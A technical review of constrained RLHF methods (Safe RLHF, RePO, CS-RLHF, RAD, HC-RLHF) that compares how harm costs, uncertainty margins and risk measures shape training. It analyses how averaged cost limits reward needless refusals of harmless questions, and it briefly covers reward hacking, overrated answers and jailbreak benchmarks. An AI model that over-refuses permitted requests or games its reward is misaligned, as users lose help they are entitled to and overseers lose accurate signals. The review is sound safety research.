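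The same experiments give another reason to train separate scoring models. The mixed models got right only 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one single-objective model got right. This comparison puts the mixed models at a disadvantage, because two models with opposite tendencies can together get nearly every item right, and no single model could match that. However, the mixed models' scores were also closer to zero on the items they got right, which suggests that combining the objectives weakened the training signal.

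### Does doubt about harm rise with novelty?

The upper bound on harm did not count against the sticker plan only because the cost models all rated it harmless. Separating the two penalties therefore helps only if uncertainty about harm does not rise with every kind of novelty, and several common methods make it likely to rise that way.

Safe RLHF collects its helpfulness and harm labels on the same set of answers. An answer unlike anything in the helpfulness data is therefore also unlike anything in the harm data, and its scores from both models may be uncertain.

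Research on bandit problems, in which a system chooses repeatedly and sees the result of each choice, makes the link exact. The algorithm in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) adds one margin to each option's estimated reward and another to its estimated cost. Both margins are larger for options unlike those already tried. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) calculates both margins from a single matrix of past data and includes a separate allowance for random variation in cost, which more data can't remove. In the simplest case, where the types of option are unrelated to each other, both margins shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√(n + 1) after n trials of that type. An untried option has about ten times the margin of one tried 99 times, for cost as well as reward. The system would start out very uncertain about the sticker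 plan's harm simply because the plan is new.

Bandit algorithms can cope with this because they keep learning. They treat doubt about an option's reward as a reason to try it, provided the upper bound on its cost is within the limit. The result then reduces the uncertainty margins for both reward and cost. Pacchiano and colleagues also assume a known safe action to fall back on, much as an assistant can always refuse. But when a developer trains an assistant against fixed scoring models, no new labels arrive, so the margins never shrink. A bonus for uncertain helpfulness would then mostly favour overrated answers.

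A measure of uncertainty can also count an answer as uncertain just because it is unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures uncertainty by how far an answer's internal features lie from those of the instruction-tuned model's typical answers. If a developer used this distance as the margin on harm, the sticker plan would get a large margin no matter how ordinary its advice was.

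Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Their system learns control tasks from a fixed dataset, without testing new actions, and estimates reward and cost separately. Training raises the estimated cost of actions outside the data above the safety limit, and the system then ignores any reward expected from them. The method outperformed several alternatives on standard control tasks, but Xu and colleagues note that the inflated costs can also spread to actions near the edge of the data. A chat assistant trained this way would lose the sticker plan, and perhaps some only slightly unusual answers too.

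To keep doubt low for the sticker plan, the cost model would have to recognize familiar, safe advice in an unfamiliar form. Labelled examples of harmless but unusual answers would probably help. Even then, the average harm score could be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that Safe RLHF's cost model rated some harmless answers unsafe and attributes this to alarming terms such as "lock picking". The sticker plan has to mention toxic gas, so every model in an ensemble might rate it harmful, in which case reducing the margin for doubt wouldn't help.

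Real estimates of uncertainty are also much less reliable than the numbers in the table. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares harm classifiers on benchmarks they weren't trained on. On average, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the classifier. *RewardUQ* warns that the free zero point mentioned earlier can also inflate the standard deviation of helpfulness scores.

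### Without a helpfulness penalty, do overrated answers win?

The sticker plan won only when the developer stopped deducting the variance of its helpfulness. But its score of 3.0 is probably too high, because the top-scoring answer among many unfamiliar ones tends to be overrated, as with the earlier 100 equally good answers. A harm limit doesn't prevent this if all the answers are harmless.

The earlier formula for the best estimate of an answer's quality, score / (1 + variance of the error), shows how far to discount such scores. It assumes that true helpfulness has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the ensemble's disagreement correctly measures its error, the best estimates are 1.83 for the stock answer, 0.92 for the sticker plan and 0.50 for the refusal. Under these assumptions, the stock answer is the best choice, and deducting the variance from helpfulness correctly selects it. With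 a separate harm limit, this deduction also ranks all three answers correctly, whereas the merged score wrongly puts the refusal ahead of the sticker plan.

The result changes if true helpfulness varies more between answers. When its standard deviation is above about 2.1, the sticker plan's best estimate is the highest, because a high score is then more likely to reflect a really good answer. A developer could check which case applies by having people rate a sample of unfamiliar answers.

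A sensible compromise is to keep a smaller penalty on helpfulness alongside the separate harm limit. The following table compares the three harmless answers under this arrangement and under the merged score:

| | λ at which the stock answer overtakes the sticker plan | λ at which the refusal overtakes the sticker plan |
|---|---|---|
| Merged score | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Upper bound on harm, helpfulness penalty | 0.46 | 1.12 |

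With the separate limit, the developer can guard more strongly against overrating before refusals start to benefit. How much the penalty protects depends on how well the measured uncertainty reflects the reward's error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that this error never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty, but mistakes that all the models share break this assumption.

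To test the protection fairly, researchers need to vary the reward model as well as the policy. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes a design that does this with an ensemble of 20 reward models. Each run uses one model as the reward and estimates the variance from the other 19, so the errors in that reward don't carry over into the estimate meant to correct it. The test measures how often the trained policy ends up worse than the reference policy, as scored by a single reward model based on human preferences. It can therefore detect overrating, but it doesn't measure harm separately.

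### When is a falsehood a harm?

Someone could also object that a confident falsehood is itself harmful, so doubts about whether an answer is true belong in its harm cost. Safe RLHF treats some falsehoods as harmful, since one of its 14 harm categories is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. That category clearly covers a claim that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, but it normally wouldn't cover a wrong date for a painting.

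The risk of an answer depends on what could happen if the user believed it. Suppose harm scores measure severity, and two answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The first, about mixing cleaning products, has a harm score of −2 if it is right and 12 if it is wrong. The second, about repairing a harmonium, scores −2 if right and −1 if wrong, since a mistake only wastes an afternoon.

| Answer | Average harm | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
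|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing cleaning products | −0.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Repairing a harmonium | −1.9 | 0.3 | −1.6 |

The upper bound excludes the answer about cleaning products and allows the one about the harmonium, although both are equally likely to be wrong. Doubt about whether an answer is true should therefore raise the harm cost when a mistake could hurt someone, and otherwise affect only the helpfulness score.

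This also limits what we can conclude from the sticker plan. The low uncertainty about its harm was reasonable because only its presentation was unusual. If the scoring models' uncertainty had been about whether its chemistry was correct, a standard deviation of 0.3 for harm would have been far too low, and excluding the answer could have been right.

A harm model may not detect falsehoods. On a factuality test, Tanwar and Atanasova's models trained for harmlessness picked the right answer 32.5% of the time, and those trained for helpfulness did so 27.7% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but a developer who wants to penalize dangerous falsehoods may need a separate fact-checker.

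If the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence, the model may learn to give wrong answers to hard problems with low confidence instead of finding right ones. *ConfClip* (2025) trains models on problems with answers that can be checked. A correct answer earns a reward equal to the model's confidence, and a wrong one loses the same amount, so a wrong answer loses 0.95 at 95% confidence but only 0.30 at 30%. *ConfClip* addresses the problem by restricting the penalty to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1, so that a hesitant mistake loses nearly as much as a confident one. A penalty for harm needs a similar safeguard, because a user who follows hesitant advice to mix bleach and vinegar will still produce chlorine gas.

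## Should the harm cost count average harm, each prompt or the worst cases?

When the assistant chose among five answers about mouldy tiles, the harm limit applied to each answer separately. Safe RLHF limits only the average harm across answers, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones.

### How refusals offset a harmful answer

Suppose ten people ask an assistant about painkillers. It refuses to answer nine of them, and each refusal has a cost of −2. It tells the tenth person to take a dangerous dose, at a cost of +10. The average cost is

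(9 · (−2) + 10) / 10 = −0.8

so the policy meets a limit of 0. Five refusals would have been enough to offset the dangerous answer.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". When they tested Beaver-v1, its average cost was −12.50, far below zero, yet the cost model scored 9.4% of its answers as harmful. They also ran Safe RLHF on prompts where the starting model's average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Training made the model no safer. One would expect this from the method's design, because the multiplier on harm falls whenever the average is under the limit.

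The cost scale makes averaging even harder to justify. On the reading given earlier, a cost of −2 means there is about a 12% chance that a labeller would call the answer harmful, and a cost of +10 means that harm is almost certain. An average limit therefore lets confidence that some answers are safe offset confidence that another is dangerous, even though the nine refusals do nothing to reduce the harm to the person who took the overdose.

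### Credit for being safer than harmless

The average limit also affects answers that are already harmless. Safe RLHF trains the policy on r − λc, so lowering an answer's cost from −2 to −6 raises its score by as much as lowering it from +4 to 0. This is why, even without an uncertainty penalty, the harmonium advice (cost −2) scored lower than a refusal (cost −6) once λ passed 0.75. With λ and the KL weight β both at 1, the four-point difference in cost multiplies the odds of the refusal over the advice by about 55.

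All prompts share one multiplier, λ, so harmful answers to some prompts can cause needless refusals of others. If the policy gives too many dangerous answers about drugs, λ rises, which favors refusing harmless questions too. A limit below zero adds to the pressure to refuse. Dai and colleagues used a limit of −3 in their later rounds, so a harmless answer with a cost of −2 counted as one point over the limit.

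Some credit for extra safety is reasonable, because a cost of −2 still leaves a 12% chance that a labeller would object, while a cost of −6 leaves only about 0.2%. But going from −6 to −10 removes almost no further risk, and a linear cost gives it the same four points of credit as going from −2 to −6.

Replacing each answer's cost c with max(c, 0) removes this credit. Positive costs stay the same and negative costs become zero, so two harmless answers both have a cost of zero.

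### Counting each violation

Peng and colleagues build their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), on this charge. They start from the strict requirement that every answer to every prompt has a cost of zero or less, and rewrite it as

average of max(c(x, y), 0) = 0

The two requirements are equivalent because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number is zero. In the painkiller example, the violation is 0 for each of the nine refusals and 10 for the dangerous answer, so the average violation is 1.0 and the policy fails.

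The training objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − λ · average of max(c(x, y), 0) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and λ changes according to

λ_new = λ_old + α · average of max(c(x, y), 0)

up to a maximum. Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, this λ never falls. Peng and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because a policy with no violations pays nothing at any λ.

No real policy reaches that point. By the same derivation as before, the best policy for a fixed λ is

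π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y), 0)) / β)

which still gives harmful answers some probability. With λ and β at 1, the charge makes an answer with a cost of 10 about 22,000 times rarer, but one with a cost of 0.1 only about 10% rarer. Severe violations disappear quickly, and mild ones persist until λ is large.

The training procedure departs from this formula by splitting each batch of answers at a cost of zero. It trains those scored as harmless for helpfulness alone and uses (r − λc) / (1 + λ) for the rest. In the experiment on Alpaca-7B, λ could rise to 15, giving helpfulness a weight of 1/16 and harm 15/16, before some further rescaling. A small error in the cost model near zero can therefore change how training treats an answer, much as Meta's switch between two scores did at its threshold. If the model scores a harmless answer at 0.3 instead of −0.3, training mostly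 pushes that answer's cost down.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models:

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Harmless, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
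| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The cost model that scored these answers was also used in training, so GPT-4o's evaluations are better evidence. They favour RePO by more than 20 percentage points on both models. Peng and colleagues attribute the gains to the new harm cost, which they see as the main difference between the methods. But they used the published Beaver-v1 as their Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B instead of training their own, and their two Llama runs used different learning rates. Part of the gain could come from these differences in training.

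Helpfulness rose with RePO and fell with Safe RLHF. This would make sense if RePO stops rewarding answers for becoming safer once they are harmless, but the experiment doesn't test that directly. The GPT-4o prompts were mostly harmful, hateful, controversial or physically unsafe requests, and the researchers don't report refusals of harmless ones.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a method, CS-RLHF, with a similar formula:

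average of r(x, y) − λ · max(average of c(x, y) − d, 0)

Here d is the limit and λ is fixed. Apart from the fixed λ, CS-RLHF's penalty differs from RePO's only in taking the average before the maximum. In the painkiller example, this order lets the dangerous answer pass, because the average cost is −0.8 and the penalty is therefore zero when d is 0. The paper acknowledges that its objective limits harm only on average, and argues that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

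Its main theorem concerns how large λ must be. Let R_max be the largest possible reward and ε the amount by which a developer will let the average cost exceed the limit d. If λ is at least R_max / ε, the best policy under the penalty has an average cost of at most d + ε and is at least as helpful as the best policy that stays within d. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.5, the theorem requires λ to be at least 20.

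The proof compares the two policies. The policy that meets the limit pays no penalty, so the policy that is best under the penalty must have a total score at least as high. It can't do that with less reward, which proves the claim about helpfulness. Now suppose its average cost exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its total score is then below

R_max − λε ≤ 0

and the policy that meets the limit would do better, provided that its own average reward isn't negative. The theorem doesn't state this condition. It requires only that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and reward models do give negative scores. Doubling λ to 2 · R_max / ε closes the gap, because the violating policy's score is then below −R_max, which no policy that meets the limit can fall below.

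A fixed penalty is simpler to run than a moving multiplier, but in theory it leads to the same policy. Let J be a policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, let "excess" be its average cost minus d, and let λ* be the value at which Safe RLHF's multiplier settles. If λ is at least λ*, then for every policy

J − λ · max(excess, 0) ≤ J − λ* · excess

Safe RLHF's best policy maximizes the right side. The two sides are equal for that policy, so it also maximizes the left side. Its formula still contains r − λ*c, and refusals of harmless questions continue to get credit for extra safety.

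In practice, CS-RLHF's training measures the average cost on each small batch of answers. A batch with several harmful answers triggers the penalty even if the overall average is under the limit. With one answer per batch, the penalty would be the same as RePO's. Averaging by batch may be one reason the fixed penalty improved results in the experiments, although the best policies are identical in theory.

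CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, so the researchers tested the two changes separately on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. With Safe RLHF's cost model, switching to the fixed penalty raised the share of answers that people judged safe from 57.0% to 67.5%. With the new cost model, the same switch raised it from 71.0% to 91.5%. The second gain is hard to interpret because the new model's costs run only from 0 to 1, while Safe RLHF's have no such bounds, so the same λ has a different effect with each model.

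The researchers also varied λ. With λ at 30, every answer scored within the limit, but helpfulness dropped sharply because training also suppressed borderline answers. They used 20 for the final policy. The theorem allows any λ above its minimum, so it does not predict this drop in helpfulness.

When CS-RLHF chooses among several finished answers, it does apply the limit to each one, using r − λ · max(c − d, 0). In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates for each, a human expert judged 76 of its answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for Safe RLHF.

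### Giving more weight to the worst answers

RePO and CS-RLHF each judge costs against a fixed line. Another approach looks at how costs are spread. The q-quantile of a policy's costs, written Q(q), is the cost that a share q of its answers don't exceed. If Q(0.9) is 3, nine answers in ten have a cost of 3 or less. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of these quantiles,

ρ = ∫ Q(q) · φ(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

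where the weights φ(q) are never negative, add up to one, and never decrease as q rises. Bad outcomes therefore count at least as much as good ones. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts all the weight on the worst outcomes. At a level of 0.9, it is the average cost of the worst tenth of answers.

The painkiller policy meets a limit of 0 on its average cost, but fails the same limit on any of the other measures in this table:

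| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.8 |
| Spectral risk with linear weights, φ(q) = 2q | 0.28 |
| Average violation, as in RePO | 1.0 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 10 |

CVaR and RePO's charge are closely related. A standard formula gives CVaR at 0.9 as the lowest value of

t + 10 · average of max(c − t, 0)

over all thresholds t. RePO uses the same kind of average with t fixed at zero. CVaR instead adjusts the threshold to the policy's own costs, so it measures the worst tenth even if all of those answers are harmless.

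Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's full distribution of harm costs with that of the reference policy. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), is separate from LARA, which Chittepu also worked on. RAD draws on first-order stochastic dominance, in which one distribution dominates another if each of its quantiles is at least as high. The reference policy's costs should dominate the trained policy's, so that the trained policy's least harmful, typical and most harmful answers are each no more harmful than the reference policy's.

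Full dominance is a demanding condition, and many pairs of distributions don't meet it in either direction. RAD therefore trains for helpfulness subject to

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The integral adds up the improvements at each quantile, with weights w(q) that the developer chooses, and κ is the total improvement required.

### Can RAD's constraint hide a worse answer?

A policy can meet κ even if its worst cost rises, because the maximum in the formula replaces every deterioration with zero. Suppose all ten of the reference policy's answers have a cost of 1, and training produces the painkiller policy, with nine costs of −2 and one of +10. Nine quantiles improve by 3 each, so with equal weights the total is 27/10, or 2.7. The policy meets a κ of 2, even though its worst cost has risen from 1 to 10.

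A plain average limit would have been stricter. The average fell from 1 to −0.8, a reduction of 1.8, so a requirement that it fall by 2 would have rejected this policy. In general,

total improvement = reduction in average cost + total deterioration

When the weights are equal, any policy that reduces its average cost by κ therefore meets RAD's constraint, and so do some policies that reduce it by less.

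Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would reject the painkiller policy, because its worst tenth has become worse. The same weakness remains within that tenth, however. Among the worst hundred of a thousand answers, improvements in 99 could hide one that became far more dangerous. To rule this out, a developer would have to limit the deteriorations themselves:

∫ max(Q_π(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq = 0

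Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen spectral risk falls by at least κ minus the weighted total of any deteriorations at individual quantiles, so it is certain to fall by the full κ only if no quantile gets worse. They say that these deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training finishes, but they report only the net difference, so readers can't check this.

Dominance also doesn't protect any particular prompt, because RAD pools the costs from all prompts before sorting them. If a policy's costs on two prompts swap, so that it now answers the first safely and the second dangerously, every quantile stays the same.

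The weights determine whether RAD rewards excess safety. The formula for its training updates implies that, ignoring some smoothing, each answer receives a bonus of λ times the total weight of the improved quantiles at or above its cost. If every quantile has improved and the weights are equal, the safest answer receives the full λ and a median one receives half, so a refusal still gains from being safer than a harmless answer. With CVaR weights at 0.9, every answer outside the worst tenth receives the same bonus, so the credit for excess safety mostly disappears.

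### How RAD performed

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with seven weighting schemes, using three random seeds for each. They tested the resulting models on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts they hadn't used in training. On BeaverTails, their cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful of two answers.

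| RAD's weights | Safe on BeaverTails | Wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0%, 22.2%, 39.8% |
| Mostly near the 0.9 quantile | 88% | 39.6%, 28.6%, 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6%, 46.5%, 24.9% |
| Linear, 2q | 94% | 34.2%, 37.0%, 28.9% |
| Power, 3q² | 96% | 30.4%, 48.9%, 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0%, 52.2%, 19.9% |
| Wang, from insurance pricing | 96% | 24.7%, 49.7%, 25.5% |

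The researchers say that RAD consistently produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven versions produced fewer. Equal weights brought no clear benefit on either test, which fits the finding that this constraint is weaker than an average limit. The versions that stress the worst answers did better. The CVaR version had the highest share of safe answers. Its average harm cost was higher than Safe RLHF's but its worst tenth of answers was safer, which is the trade-off a developer would choose CVaR to make.

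On HarmBench, the gains over Safe RLHF are small. For four of the versions, nearly half or more of the comparisons ended in ties, and several differences are within the variation between seeds. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak judge for this purpose. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated in the tests of LARA, so it may partly be rewarding more helpful answers.

According to the reward model, the CVaR, linear and single-quantile versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the other four were about equally helpful. The CVaR version's result is a little surprising, since its weights don't push most answers to become safer. Perhaps the training that suppressed its worst answers also affected harmless ones that resembled them. The researchers didn't count refusals.

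### Risk aversion applied to the reward

Earlier work applied CVaR to the reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the average reward among the lowest share α of outcomes,

CVaR_α(R) = average of R, given that R is at or below its α-quantile

and trains the policy to raise this average. The method uses an existing reward model for the task at hand. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same idea, and calls raising the lowest rewards equivalent to the more usual practice of lowering the highest costs.

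The two are equivalent if the cost is the reward with its sign reversed. They differ when separate models score helpfulness and harm. Suppose the nine refusals in the painkiller example have a helpfulness score of −1 and the dangerous answer, which is fluent and specific, has a score of 3. The lowest tenth of rewards is then a refusal. Training on CVaR would push the assistant to refuse less often, which is welcome, but it would do nothing to prevent the overdose. Risk aversion on the reward guards against harm only if the reward measures harm, as a score for toxic language would.

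Quantile reward models, such as the one in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), also describe a different spread from RAD's. They use quantile regression, which estimates chosen quantiles of an outcome instead of its average, to return a range of possible scores for a single answer. RAD's quantiles describe how scores vary across many answers, with one score per answer. A developer could penalize an answer for the low end of its own range of helpfulness scores, but that would act like the uncertainty penalties described earlier, not like a harm cost.

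### When the cost model is wrong

RePO, CS-RLHF and RAD all address outcome risk using one cost model's scores, and none of them measures how uncertain that model is. They can therefore miss the new payment-app fraud, as Safe RLHF could. If the model mistakenly gives the fraud a cost of −1, it adds nothing to RePO's violations, lowers any average that is above −1, and probably stays out of the worst tenth. HC-RLHF, an extension of Safe RLHF, adds a margin for uncertainty, but only to the average cost over a sample of answers.

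Focusing on the worst cases can even make the cost model's errors matter more. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a true cost of −2, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. As with the 100 equally good answers earlier, the errors nearly cancel in the average but not at the extreme. The average estimate for the worst tenth is about +1.5, so a limit of 0 on CVaR would reject a policy that gives only harmless answers. Training would make the answers with the highest estimated costs less likely, and the sticker plan, which has to mention toxic gas, could easily be one of them.

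## What if the model that scores harm is itself unsure?

Suppose a developer measures an average cost of −0.5 and concludes that an assistant meets its harm limit of zero. The conclusion could be wrong because the developer tested too few prompts and was lucky, or because the cost model gives inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in its training data. People may also disagree about which answers are harmful, in which case there is no single right score to estimate.

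These doubts have different remedies, and an ensemble of cost models would reveal only some of them:

| Source of doubt | What reduces it | What five separately trained cost models would show |
|---|---|---|
| Too few test prompts | More prompts | Nothing: they may agree on every answer tested |
| Unfamiliar answers | Labels for similar answers | Different scores, unless they share a mistake |
| Disagreement among people | Clearer rules, or a decision about whose view counts | Similar scores, often near zero |

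### A margin in training and a test afterwards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* deals with the shortage of test prompts. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets, trains the policy on one and tests it on the other. The test calculates

upper bound = average cost + t · SD / √n

where n is the number of test prompts and SD is the standard deviation of the costs. The constant t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the chance of error that the developer accepts. With δ at 0.1 and a large n, t is about 1.28. If the upper bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the trained policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

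Suppose the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 5. With 100 test prompts, the upper bound on the average is about 0.15, which is above a limit of zero, so the policy fails. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound drops to −0.40 and the policy passes.

To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF trains the policy under a stricter constraint:

average cost + K(δ) · SD ≤ limit, with K(δ) = 4 · t_B / √B + 2 · t_n / √n

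Here B is the number of answers in a training step, and t_B and t_n are the t-values for samples of size B and n. The researchers found that the multipliers 4 and 2 worked well. The multipliers increase the margin because training checks the constraint repeatedly, which gives an unsafe policy many chances to look safe by luck.

With the researchers' settings, K(δ) is about 0.5 if B counts the answers on all four processors, or about 1 if it counts those on one. The test adds only 0.02 standard deviations to the average cost. If the standard deviation is 5, an average cost below about −0.1 would pass the test, but training pushes it below about −2.5 in the first case or −5 in the second.

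This large margin also changes which answers training discourages. The formula for HC-RLHF's training updates implies that, apart from a constant, each answer is charged

λ · [c + K(δ) · (c − average cost)² / (2 · SD)]

Suppose the average cost is −4, the standard deviation is 4 and K(δ) is 0.5. The credit for reducing an answer's cost by one point is then 2λ at a cost of +4, λ at −4 and zero at −12. HC-RLHF therefore gives more credit for improving the most harmful answers and less for making very safe answers even safer. For a refusal slightly safer than average, the credit is still close to λ.

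### How HC-RLHF performed

The researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ set to 0.1 and 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data each time. None of the returned policies exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence for the guarantee. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe policy.

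A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, using Llama 3.2-3B:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Each entry comes from a single run. HC-RLHF aims below the stated limit, so one would expect it to do better here. Safe RLHF trained with a limit of −11 might also have met a limit of −9.

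The researchers also had a language model compare answers to 100 unseen prompts. They describe the judge as GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. HC-RLHF's results against Safe RLHF were:

| Starting model and quality judged | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
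| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The gains in helpfulness are fairly clear, but those in harmlessness are less certain, because a gap like 46 to 29 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also tends to blend the two qualities, so the two results are not independent evidence.

It is odd that a stricter harm limit came with more helpful answers. One possible reason is that HC-RLHF gives less credit for extreme safety, which leaves more room for useful answers. Another is that HC-RLHF training used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original Safe RLHF. The paper reports no refusal rates, which might have helped explain the result.

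### What the guarantee covers

HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning an unsafe policy is at most δ. A policy is unsafe if its true average cost is above the limit, and HC-RLHF returns a policy only when the upper bound on that average is within the limit. It can therefore return an unsafe policy only if the true average is higher than its upper bound, and under the t-distribution the probability of this is at most δ.

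The "true average" in this proof is the average score that the learned cost model would give over all prompts from the same source. The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from that source and that their average cost follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a large sample. It never compares the model's scores with actual harm, so it doesn't require the cost model to be right.

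Suppose 5% of a policy's answers help with the new payment-app fraud, and the cost model scores them −1 when the correct cost is +10. The policy's average learned cost is −0.2, with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is −0.1, so the policy passes, although its correct average cost is +0.35. Testing 400,000 prompts would shrink the margin from 0.10 to 0.01, but the error would still be 0.55. The guarantee therefore covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts.

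The guarantee also requires users' prompts to resemble those in the test, but harmful requests may become more common after release, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

Even within these assumptions, a policy that passes may have less than a 90% chance of being safe. If every candidate is unsafe, every policy that passes is unsafe, even if few pass. A developer who keeps retraining after failures also loses the protection. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

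HC-RLHF's limit of zero also has no clear meaning. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's classification terms, so shifting all the costs by an arbitrary amount could turn a pass into a failure. Restoring those terms would fix this without changing the test.

### Can a cost model's confidence be trusted?

A developer needs a margin on the harm score of each unfamiliar answer. The cost model's own confidence might seem an obvious basis for that margin, because each cost on Safe RLHF's scale corresponds to a probability of harm and so appears to reflect the model's uncertainty.

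Research on guard models, which are classifiers that check prompts and answers for harmful content, suggests that such figures are unreliable. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that existing guard models tended to be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often newer ones were wrong while more than 90% confident. Some of the most accurate classifiers had some of the less reliable confidence estimates. On Safe RLHF's scale, a harmful answer that the model was more than 90% confident was safe would have a cost below about −2.2, and few developers would think to check it.

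*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that a model's uncertainty is not a safety signal unless someone has checked it against real outcomes. One way to check is to measure how often a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a harmless one. If the figure is near 50%, the score is useless for detecting harm. The paper's experiments are on navigation, and it argues for the link to language models but doesn't test that link.

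An ensemble of cost models could provide a better margin, like the one that excluded the pond powder in the example of the mouldy tiles. An ensemble should work better with Safe RLHF's cost models than with ordinary reward models, because the classification terms give all the members roughly the same zero point. The members could still share mistakes, as reward models do.

There seems to be little or no published work that trains a language model this way. In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues listed the main successors to Safe RLHF in their paper on LARA, including HC-RLHF, RAD and SafeDPO, but none of the listed methods uses an ensemble or a Bayesian estimate of the cost model. Banerjee and colleagues list many such methods, but for reward models. Neither list is exhaustive, so such work may exist.

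Two projects come close to answering this question. *MultiRisk* (2025) seeks helpful answers that stay within separate limits on two harm scores and an uncertainty score. However, the uncertainty score measures how improbable the answer was under the model that wrote it, and doesn't directly measure whether the harm scores are right. Tulane University's funded research project *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding* plans to estimate the uncertainty of both rewards and costs. The one publication it lists so far is about reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

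### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning have studied uncertain costs for longer, mostly in small artificial problems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, consider a system that takes H actions in each episode and moves among a finite number of states. It doesn't know the rewards, the costs or where each action leads. The expected total cost of every episode must stay within a limit, even while the system is learning.

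Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates each action's reward and cost as

optimistic reward = observed average + a · √(Z / N)

pessimistic cost = observed average + b · √(Z / N)

where N is how often the system has tried that action in the same situation, and Z grows slowly with the planned number of episodes. As in the bandit algorithms described earlier, doubt makes an action look both more rewarding and more costly. The constants satisfy

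a = b · (1 + 4H / (limit − c₀))

where c₀ is the expected cost of a policy already known to be safe. With ten actions per episode, a limit of 5 and a c₀ of 1, the bonus for reward is 11 times the margin for cost. It has to be large because pessimism about cost rules out many policies that are really safe, and the bonus encourages the system to explore despite this.

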